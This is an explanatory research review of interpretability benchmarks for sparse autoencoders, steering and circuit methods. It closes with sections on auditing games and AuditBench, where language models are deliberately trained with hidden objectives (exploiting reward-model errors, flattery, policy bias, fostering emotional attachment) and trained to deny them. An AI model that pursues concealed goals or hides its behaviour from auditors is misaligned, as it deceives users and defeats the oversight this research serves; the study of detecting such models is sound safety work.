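A score can be repeatable and rise during training while measuring the wrong thing. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations, each a weighted sum of a few of 16,384 known directions. Some directions are common and others rare, and some can be active only when a more general one is, as "poodle" implies "dog".

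Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. Each SAE had 4,096 units, enough for roughly the most common quarter of the features. Chanin measured each SAE's true quality by pairing its units with the known directions and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. A good metric should rank the SAEs in about the same order as this average.

Sparse probing did fairly well, with correlations between +0.48 and +0.87 for concepts the SAEs had room to represent, but it can't separate good SAEs from very good ones. When the probe used 16 units, almost every SAE classified single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, although the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

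Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting. Its correlation was higher, at +0.42, on features the SAEs had no room for, where a sound metric should show no relationship. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of +0.65 with 10 units switched off and −0.64 with 500 switched off. Even at 10 units, it ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the known features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Its correlation also ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data, though Chanin trained only five SAEs on each variant. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

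This test could not include RAVEL, because RAVEL needs a language model that answers questions about cities and the artificial data involves no such model. RAVEL's reliability is well established for a fixed SAE, but nobody has used this kind of test to show that it favours SAEs with truer features.

Chanin checked whether RAVEL's score falls when an SAE is obviously broken. It fell from 0.697 to 0.291 for an SAE with random weights, and to 0.290 when Chanin shuffled the directions that the units stand for. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790 after the shuffle because it depends only on when each unit is active. RAVEL passes a test that some other metrics fail, but telling a working SAE from a broken one is much easier than ranking two working ones.

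### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder test by using SAEs that were only partly random. An SAE's encoder determines which units are active, and its decoder gives each unit a direction and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activation. The researchers held one part at or near its random starting values and trained the rest normally. If a benchmark rewards SAEs for learning real features, these partly random SAEs should score much worse than fully trained ones.

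The table shows the average of three seeds for one design, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one unit | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match fully trained SAEs on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), but these figures come from different baselines. The baseline that matches on RAVEL has a decoder that could change slightly during training, and it does worse on sparse probing than the baseline with a frozen decoder. Baselines with a fully frozen component scored clearly lower on RAVEL, between 0.40 and 0.64 on the same layer.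 Across 30 comparisons covering three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better on RAVEL in 20, on sparse probing in 21 and on variance explained in all 30.

The strongest baseline is also less random than it sounds. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a direction can do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the units could have learned a good deal about real features within this constraint. Korznikov and colleagues infer that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions rather than finding features, because they calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 starting points having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given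 true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That calculation does not rule out learned similarities of 0.6.

Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduced the RAVEL score only to 0.681. This result is better evidence for Korznikov and colleagues' view, although the limit still allows a similarity of 0.31 with a feature.

The trained mask that selects units for RAVEL may explain part of the result. It chooses from tens of thousands of units, so it might assemble a good intervention from units that individually mean little. Some of the score would then be due to the mask rather than the SAE.

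The results from the other two layers add little. On layer 19 of Gemma, fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 on RAVEL and the restricted ones scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs scored about 0.53 and the restricted ones about 0.48 to 0.52. An empty feature also scores about 0.5, so even the fully trained SAEs barely beat it in these layers. A near tie here therefore doesn't show that random parts are as good as learned ones.

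Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the metrics rather than a verdict on SAEs. They ask researchers who propose a new SAE to report results for the restricted versions as well. Chanin found that SAEs with fully random weights failed on RAVEL, which limits the criticism. The score therefore depends on training, but an SAE can apparently score well with much less freedom to learn directions than its users would assume.

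Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test on artificial data, this time with as many units as there were features. When some features were much rarer than others, the SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. All four found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real model. But if SAEs trained on real models behave the same way, they would be least reliable for concepts that are rarely active, which could include a goal that affects only a few replies.

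### Can a method score well without finding a concept?

RAVEL and MIB give a method credit when swapping the feature it identifies produces the expected answer. This seems a stronger test than predicting a label, because it checks what the model does. But the method also chooses how to translate activations into features and back, and a sufficiently flexible translation could produce the expected answer by itself.

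DAS can only rotate the space of activations and then swap some of the new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what would happen if a method could use any reversible function instead. They prove that one could then match any algorithm to any neural network with perfect intervention accuracy, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are
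- every input produces a different activation in every layer
- some activation in each layer can produce each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps
- the network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

For example, if every sentence produces a different activation, a flexible enough function can map each activation back to its sentence. It can then calculate any variable a researcher chooses, such as the number of vowels, and store it in one of the new coordinates. When the researcher swaps that coordinate, the reverse function can output an activation that makes the model give the expected answer. The intervention succeeds every time, even if the model never counted vowels.

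Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions on Pythia, a family of small language models. The task was indirect object identification, and the algorithm's only variable recorded the order of the two names. With a non-linear function, intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on untrained models with random weights. It was also high on trained models that were too small to do the task, so the result doesn't depend on the theorem's last condition.

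The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible function scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage, including before training. A linear function, like the one in DAS, came close to 100 per cent only for the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

This difference is the best defence of DAS, because its score on this task was low when the model couldn't do the task and high when it could. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that their theorem shows only that a perfect function exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In one of their experiments, even the non-linear function stayed at about 50 per cent when the variable was a copy of the first part of the input. They think the function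 was too small. However, the high scores on random language models came from held-out examples, so simple memorisation of the training pairs can't explain them.

Restricting methods to linear functions avoids the problem only if models represent concepts linearly, and some concepts may not be linear. A benchmark that permits only linear methods would miss those concepts, but one that permits any function would give high scores to methods that find concepts the model doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a point between these extremes. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, where a complex probe can learn a label that the model doesn't use.

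In 2024, Makelov and others criticized linear methods too, warning of "interpretability illusions", in which swapping a subspace gives the expected answer by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Wu and others replied that good explanations can also count as illusions under that definition. Sutter and colleagues mention both the criticism and the counterarguments, but their own objection concerns how flexible the function is.

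The problem already affects MIB's leaderboard, where the two non-linear variants of DAS beat the ordinary version on city attributes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* cites Sutter and colleagues' result and calls for more controls to check that such methods find variables the model uses.

Two results suggest that the gains aren't simply due to flexibility. The more complex variant passes activations through an extra small network during training, while the simpler one only applies a nonlinear function to them, yet the complex variant did no better on cities. The simpler variant also did no better than DAS on the carry in two-digit addition, averaging 53 to DAS's 54. Mueller and colleagues suspect that models may have no carry variable, but a method flexible enough to create any variable should have been able to create that one. This evidence is modest because the more complex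 variant has no result for the carry.

A more direct control would be to run each method on a copy of the language model with random weights. The copy contains no information about cities, so a method that still turned "Europe" into "Asia" would have to supply that information itself. Subtracting each method's score on the copy from its score on the real model would make comparisons between flexible and simple methods fairer.

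### A circuit with a known answer

MIB's circuit track offers a rare chance to compare a benchmark score with a known answer about a neural network. Circuits in this track include the connections between components, called edges. To score a circuit, Mueller and colleagues replace the activations outside it with activations from a different input and calculate its faithfulness:

*f* = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty circuit)] / [*m*(full model) − *m*(empty circuit)]

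*m* measures how strongly the output favours the correct answer over the answer that would be correct for the other input. If *m* is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the tested circuit, then *f* is 0.75 and the tested circuit's distance from the full model is 0.25. The benchmark averages this distance over circuits of many sizes, so a lower score is better.

For an ordinary language model, nobody can say whether a circuit with a low distance is the right one. Mueller and colleagues therefore followed the approach of InterpBench, an earlier collection of models with known circuits. They trained a model to perform indirect object identification using a circuit they had specified, then used AUROC to measure how well each method's scores separated that circuit's edges from the others.

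| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
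| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Edge activation patching replaces the activation on one edge at a time and measures how much the output changes. It is exact but slow, and the attribution methods are faster approximations of it. As expected, it did best on GPT-2, though by a small margin. On the known circuit it did worse than the random control, with an AUROC of 0.28, which means it usually ranked real edges below irrelevant ones.

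Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for its uneven results. They ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it tests each edge separately, which may poorly predict what happens when many edges change together. They add that a method that considers many edges at once wasn't the best either.

Results also differ for methods other than edge activation patching. Mueller and colleagues tested ten methods, apart from the random control, on all three models. Across the ten, the rank correlation between recovering the known circuit and doing well on GPT-2 is −0.03. Without edge activation patching, it is 0.35. For Qwen-2.5, with all ten methods, the correlation is 0.65, about the level needed for statistical significance. The distance score might therefore be a good guide to the true circuit in one model and useless in another, or the difference might be due to chance. Several of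 the ten are variants of one method, so the ten provide less evidence than ten independent methods would.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the known circuit is in a different model from the ones that supply the distance scores. Edge activation patching might find the right circuit in GPT-2 but fail in a model that researchers trained to follow a design. Or its circuits in GPT-2 might reproduce the model's behaviour without being the ones the model uses. Measuring the distance on the model with the known circuit would help separate these explanations, because each method would then have both scores for the same network.

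## Do rankings hold across concepts and scoring procedures?

A ranking of methods on continents can be extended to hidden goals only if it holds for a new concept and under a new scoring procedure. MIB covers several concepts but scores them all with interchange interventions, so its results bear on whether rankings hold across concepts. AxBench scores the same concepts in two ways, by steering and by concept detection, so its results bear on whether rankings hold across scoring procedures.

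### Five methods on other concepts

MIB tests DAS, the three learned masks and the full-vector swap on most of its tasks. The table shows the accuracies that Mueller and colleagues report for Gemma-2, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. In the multiple-choice tasks, "position" is the place of the correct option and "answer" is its letter.

| Method | Continent | Colour questions, answer | Colour questions, position | Science questions, answer | Science questions, position | Addition, carry |
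|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 31 (35) |
| Mask on neurons | 66 (71) | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 33 (43) |
| Mask on PCA | 63 (70) | 57 (96) | 52 (81) | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 32 (44) |
| Mask on SAE | 64 (72) | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 32 (44) |
| Full vector | 48 (62) | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 63 (100) | 43 (74) | 29 (35) |

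The rank correlations below are new calculations from the scores published by Mueller and colleagues, who don't compare the rankings across tasks. Each correlation compares the ranking on continents with the ranking on another variable, within the same model and using the same summary of the layers. Tied methods share the average of their ranks.

| Compared with continent | Gemma-2, layer average | Gemma-2, best layer | Llama-3.1, layer average | Llama-3.1, best layer |
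|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.82 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Language | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Colour questions, answer | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Colour questions, position | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Science questions, answer | 0.90 | −0.80 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Science questions, position | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Addition, carry | 0.36 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When scores are averaged across layers, the methods rank in nearly the same order for different concepts. For continents in Gemma-2, the order is DAS, neurons, SAE, PCA, full vector. For the answer to the colour questions, only PCA and the full vector swap places, so the correlation between the two rankings is 0.9. With five methods, only a perfect match would be statistically significant, but the pattern recurs in both models and for concepts as different as a country and a position in a list.

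Addition is the exception in Gemma-2. At each method's best layer, DAS ties with the full vector for last place at 35, behind PCA and SAE at 44. This is weak evidence against DAS, because Mueller and colleagues describe all the Gemma-2 results on addition as at chance. A swap that changed nothing would be right on about a quarter of the test pairs, since random pairs make up half of the test and half of those call for no change. The methods find slightly more in Llama-3.1, which reads a two-digit number as one token, and their order there is exactly the same as on continents.

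### Why the best layer reorders the methods

The choice between the layer average and the best layer affects the rankings more. On the answer to the colour questions in Gemma-2, the full vector ranks fourth by layer average but first by best layer, with a score of 100. The two rankings of methods for this variable correlate at only 0.1.

This is because a method doesn't always have to isolate anything to succeed on this variable. After the swap, the model should give the second question's answer letter. In some layers, presumably late ones, the activation at the last token contains little except the letter the model is about to output, so copying the whole activation copies the right letter. In other layers, it also contains the position of the correct option. A full swap transfers that position too, and the model may then pick the wrong letter, which lowers the average to 61. Swapping the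 full vector can't succeed this way on continents, because half of the test prompts ask about attributes that should stay the same, and even its best layer there reaches only 62.

All five methods' best-layer scores on the answer variable also fall between 90 and 100, so differences of a few points determine their order. The −0.50 in the table partly reflects this ceiling effect.

Neither the best-layer score nor the average across layers is clearly right for an auditor. Someone who plans to intervene in one layer cares about the best layer, and the average lowers a method's score for failing in layers where the concept may not be present. But finding the best layer requires labelled test pairs, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't have.

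### Agreement inside MIB

Every correlation above comes from the same scoring procedure, and sharing a procedure can by itself produce agreement. In MIB, DAS learns its directions by maximising the same accuracy that the benchmark reports, though on separate training data. The three masks also train on this accuracy but can only select from existing coordinates. The full vector involves no training. Mueller and colleagues find it unsurprising that DAS comes first, and they treat its score as a "skyline" to compare unsupervised methods against.

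If training on the score practically guarantees first place for DAS and last place for the full vector, only the three masks can change places. Even if their order were random, two rankings would correlate at 0.8 on average and never below 0.6. For Gemma-2, excluding addition, the observed average correlation is 0.87 using layer averages. Most of that agreement could come from the fixed first and last places.

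The middle of the ranking, where readers would most need the benchmark's help, is less stable. In Gemma-2, the mask on SAE units beats the mask on principal components on all three city attributes and on the answer to the colour questions, but loses on the other three multiple-choice variables. Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA does badly on the colour questions because that task has only about 100 training examples. If so, the result depends on the amount of data as well as the concept.

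They have a good reason for using interchange interventions. Adding noise to an activation, or fixing it at a constant, can put the model in a state it never reaches on real text, whereas an interchange intervention uses only values that the component takes on some actual input. They also regard locating a mechanism and confirming its causal role as a key goal of the field. For someone with that goal, training on interventions is a sensible way to build a method, and the resulting score is relevant.

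In MIB's circuit track, a method can score much better when it matches the scoring procedure. Edge attribution patching can estimate a connection's importance by substituting either its activation on a different input, as the benchmark does when scoring, or an average activation. On GPT-2, the matched version comes much closer to the full model, with a distance of 0.03 against 0.29 for the average. On Qwen-2.5 the gap is small, at 0.15 against 0.18. On the model with a known circuit, the only one where researchers know the right answer, the average does slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73, though this comparison involves a different network.

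In this part of MIB, indirect object identification comes closest to a second procedure. It scores methods by their squared error in predicting how strongly the model prefers one name over another. Among the four methods tested, DAS again ranks first and the full vector last, but the intervention is the same as before. The shared procedure could explain much of the agreement within MIB, as a shared format did for some of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared, and only a different procedure can test that.

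### AxBench scores detection and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested whether methods can recognise a concept in text and whether they can make a model write about it. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, were sampled from a public list of labels for SAE units, with 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, a language model wrote example responses that included it, and the supervised methods trained on 144 examples.

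For detection, each method scores new passages, and the benchmark reports the AUROC. Some negative passages are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in a different sense.

For steering, the method changes the model's activations while the model answers ordinary instructions. Another language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "bridge" endlessly. Wu and colleagues use half of the ten instructions for each concept to choose the strength of the intervention and the other half to test it.

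Nine methods have scores on both tasks, averaged here over the four layers.

| Method | How it works | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | learns a direction that separates the examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | learns one direction for both tasks together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
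| Prompting | asks a model to rate or include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, unit chosen with examples | uses the unit that best classifies the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | learns a vector that makes the example responses more likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Linear artificial tomography | finds the main direction among differences between pairs of activations | 0.712 | 0.127 |
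| SAE, unit chosen by label | uses the unit whose public label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | uses the main direction of variation among positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The rank correlation between detection and steering, calculated from these averages, is 0.33, or 0.29 excluding prompting. Nine methods are too few to show that either correlation differs from zero, or to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

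The low correlation doesn't seem to come from unstable scores. Between the earlier layer of the 2B model and that of the 9B model, the detection rankings correlate at 0.87 and the steering rankings at 0.98; these figures are also new calculations from the published scores. The two layers were scored by the same procedure but differ in language model and list of concepts. Changing the procedure reorders the methods far more than changing the model and the concepts.

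Campbell and Fiske warned about this pattern, but it has a more charitable interpretation, which is that detection and steering may be different abilities rather than two measures of one ability. A probe needs only a direction that separates two sets of examples, and it can use anything that accompanies the concept, so steering the model along that direction may not produce the concept. The SAE results also support this interpretation, because using labelled examples to choose the unit raises the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowers the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. On either interpretation, a single ranking of methods by their ability to "find concepts" would mislead some readers.

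A classifier that only counts words and uses no activations reaches a detection score of 0.914, so many of the concepts must be easy to recognise from vocabulary. A high detection score is therefore poor evidence that a method would detect a goal, which a model might pursue in many different words.

### Did the benchmark treat SAEs fairly?

Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs are not competitive on either task, but they blamed part of the poor result on the concept list. An automated procedure had written the labels, and it tends to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. If a label is wrong, the benchmark tests a unit on a concept that the unit doesn't represent. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) makes the more basic objection that AxBench assumes a fixed set of concepts in advance, while unsupervised methods usually discover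 different ones.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame poor steering on the choice of units. They distinguish units that respond to certain words in the input from units that make the model produce certain words, and find that few units do both strongly. To identify the second kind, they amplify a unit while the model reads "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with the unit become more likely. The distinction helps explain why choosing units by how well they classify text doesn't improve steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the units most strongly correlated with a behaviour aren't the best for steering.

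Arad and colleagues report that their filter makes SAEs two to three times as good at steering on AxBench, but the improvement appears smaller in their own figures.

| SAE steering score, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement came before any filtering. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this. They didn't rerun the other methods, whose scores might also have risen if they had. The filter also removes concepts whose units steer badly, while the competing methods were scored on all 500 concepts. The filtered SAE score of 0.470 in that layer, against 0.401 for ReFT-r1, therefore doesn't show that SAEs steer better.

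Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched SAE units to these tags and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, the SAE's steering score then roughly matched AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning models with less compute, but was still lower than prompting's. However, prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the new concepts were probably easier than the original ones, which the LoRA score is based on. More convincingly, the gap between SAEs and prompting nearly closed on the rating for whether the output includes the concept, which suggests that bad labels had hurt SAEs.

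Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that clearly matched a label but the judge rated 0 for the concept. In a small trial, students gave somewhat higher ratings than a language model, with no clear sign that either favoured particular methods. A judge that underrates every method equally would not change the ranking.

The ranking of steering methods also stayed the same under at least one change to the scoring rules. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compared methods using only the concepts on which every method's answers met a minimum threshold for fluency and instruction-following. The methods ranked in the same order at every threshold, although the strictest usable threshold left 11 of 50 concepts.

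AxBench tests concepts that are either present or absent. *MAxBench* (2026) extends the approach to concepts with several possible values, such as continent. Methods that describe a concept by several directions and a starting point recover these concepts more reliably than methods that use a single direction, and much of the advantage comes from the starting point. On sufficiently capable models, no method consistently beats prompting, as in AxBench, although prompting requires someone to name the concept.

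### Probing on 113 datasets

A third procedure tests only whether a method helps to classify text. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks include recognising front-page headlines, identifying basketball players and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most experiments used Gemma-2-9B.

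Each SAE probe was a classifier trained on the SAE units whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. The competing methods used the original activations and ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks.

For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data, then compared test results with and without SAE probes among the options. Picking the best of many SAE probes by their test results would have exaggerated their value. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

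They then tried conditions in which an SAE's ready-made concepts might help:

- only a few training examples, down to two
- very unequal classes, with as few as 5 per cent of examples in one of them
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test examples that differed from the training examples, such as text in another language.

SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of the settings tested. When labels were wrong or test examples had been changed, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In one of the changed datasets, an SAE unit detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 after the text was translated into French.

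How often SAE probes beat other methods depends heavily on which tokens each method can use. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the other methods on 2.2 per cent of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6 per cent when the SAE probes could use every token and the other methods still used only the last one, but fell to 8.7 per cent when the other methods could use every token too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, agrees that the choice of baseline matters here, but cautions that it may not explain every disagreement between studies of SAE probes, because the studies also differ in their classifiers and selected features.

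One result does favour SAEs. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE unit that responded to ungrammatical text and often disagreed with the labels. By majority vote, three language models judged 25 per cent of a sample of the labels to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this single unit was much more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. This is only one dataset, and logistic regression also helped reveal the errors. But the result suggests that an unsupervised method could be useful for detecting deception, where labels are often wrong.

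MIB, AxBench and the probing study use different procedures, but all three find that methods that learn directly from labelled examples of a named concept usually do better than SAEs. This is convergent evidence for choosing a labelled method when researchers have a named concept and labelled examples. Because all three procedures depend on both, their results can't show which method would do best without them.

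### Have newer SAEs closed the gap?

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. Papers from 2026 report larger gains. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changes the rule for which SAE units activate, so that an activation's direction matters more than its size. This raises the accuracy of the best single unit on eight SAEBench datasets from 0.667 to about 0.81. The gain is far larger than the variation between training seeds, but it is measured against a standard SAE, not a probe on the original activations.

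Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, write that improved SAEs, including their own, have answered the objections based on the 113 datasets. Their SAE first transforms the activations, then uses the same directions to detect concepts and to rebuild the activations. It beats the other SAEs they tested and the original activations on 36 classification tasks from SAEBench.

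Their results don't fully support the claim. In the comparison with the original activations, the classifier could use at most 32 neurons, while Kantamneni and colleagues' plain probes could use the whole activation. On the 113 datasets, the new design improves only marginally on older SAEs. In a version with more units, a Matryoshka SAE from 2024 roughly matches the new design in one layer and beats it in another. A clear lead on one benchmark shrinks or disappears on another with a broader set of concepts, even though both train classifiers on a few SAE units.

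## Which methods find goals hidden in a model?

In MIB, AxBench and the probing study, researchers name a concept before they use any method to look for it, but an auditor searching for a hidden goal doesn't know in advance what the goal is.

Researchers can test this kind of search with blind audits of model organisms. They train a behaviour into a model, then check an investigator's description against what they trained. They can repeat the audit with different tools to see which ones help.

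### An auditing game for people

Marks and others introduced such tests, which they call auditing games, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models. A reward model is a network that predicts how people will rate a reply, and developers use its predictions to train language models. If a reward model wrongly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, for example, the model they trained would add chocolate whether or not it suited the dish.

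Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs helped because teams could inspect which units became active. So SAEs can help find a goal that nobody has named, which RAVEL and MIB don't score. But we can't tell from this game how much SAEs helped, since the successful teams could also search the training data.

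People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced them with an AI agent. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it used an interpretability tool and came to suspect that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. A single run found the hidden objective 13 per cent of the time, partly because the agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling findings from many parallel runs raised the figure to 42 per cent. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to finding the objective. It had also used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated the results. A single model with a single objective is also a poor basis for ranking methods.

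### AuditBench's 56 models

AuditBench uses many more targets, 14 behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering every user, show in ordinary replies. Others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. One is a secret wish for users to become emotionally attached, the kind of goal an auditor would struggle to turn into training pairs for DAS.

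They planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4, and later told it in a prompt that it was PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted to their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated system collected confessions, and another language model rewrote them to remove the admission. The researchers then trained each model with one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on the rewritten replies. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) does this and also trains it away from the original confessions, which made confessions rarer still. The benchmark has 56 models, one for each combination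 of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession.

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses, and another model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on every model in every configuration, so each configuration's overall score comes from 896 audits. Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, because an investigator that always listed flattery would sometimes be right by luck, but the limit is the same for every tool.

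### Which tools helped the investigator?

Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. Three of those in AuditBench depart from the usual chat format. Text completion makes the model continue raw text, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces its reply to begin with words the investigator chooses. Each has a scaffolded version, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the results together.

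| Investigator's tools | Success, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat with text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Chat with scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat with scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat with scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat with summaries from Petri, an automated testing system | 30.9% |
| Chat with honesty steering | 22.3% |

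The five white-box tools read or change a model's activations. Two of them steer the model by adding a vector to its activations. Honesty steering uses a vector that separates honest from deceptive replies, and the other method uses one derived from prefilled confessions. The remaining three are sparse autoencoders (SAEs), activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations) and the logit lens, which shows the words a middle layer's activations would produce if the model stopped there.

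Whether these five tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average success of white-box tools, compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points higher (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Demonstrations | SFT | within 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

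Honesty steering lowers all these averages. In the first row, it scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51 per cent, 11 points above chat alone. On the other three kinds of model, honesty steering averaged about 14 points below chat alone. If the gap was similar on each kind, the other four tools were only about one point worse than chat alone on the KTO models, so they seem to have been useless on these harder targets but not harmful. Activation oracles and prefill-based steering were the best of the five tools, while SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model.

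Scaffolded text completion had similarly uneven success. It found the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of audits of document-trained models with SFT and 82.6 per cent with KTO. Its overall score of 58.0 implies an average of only about 31 per cent on models trained on demonstrations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will presumably write similar documents when asked to continue raw text. The tool may then recover the training material rather than reveal a goal, and it would be much less useful for a goal that arose in some other way.

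For models trained with both demonstrations and KTO, nine of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and the best beat it by only 2.1 points.

SAEs did make a large difference in one case. One model criticises proposals to regulate AI when users discuss specific legislation. In its document-trained version with SFT, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. Prompted by units related to AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias showed. If SAEs made no difference, a gap this large would appear in fewer than 2 per cent of comparisons.

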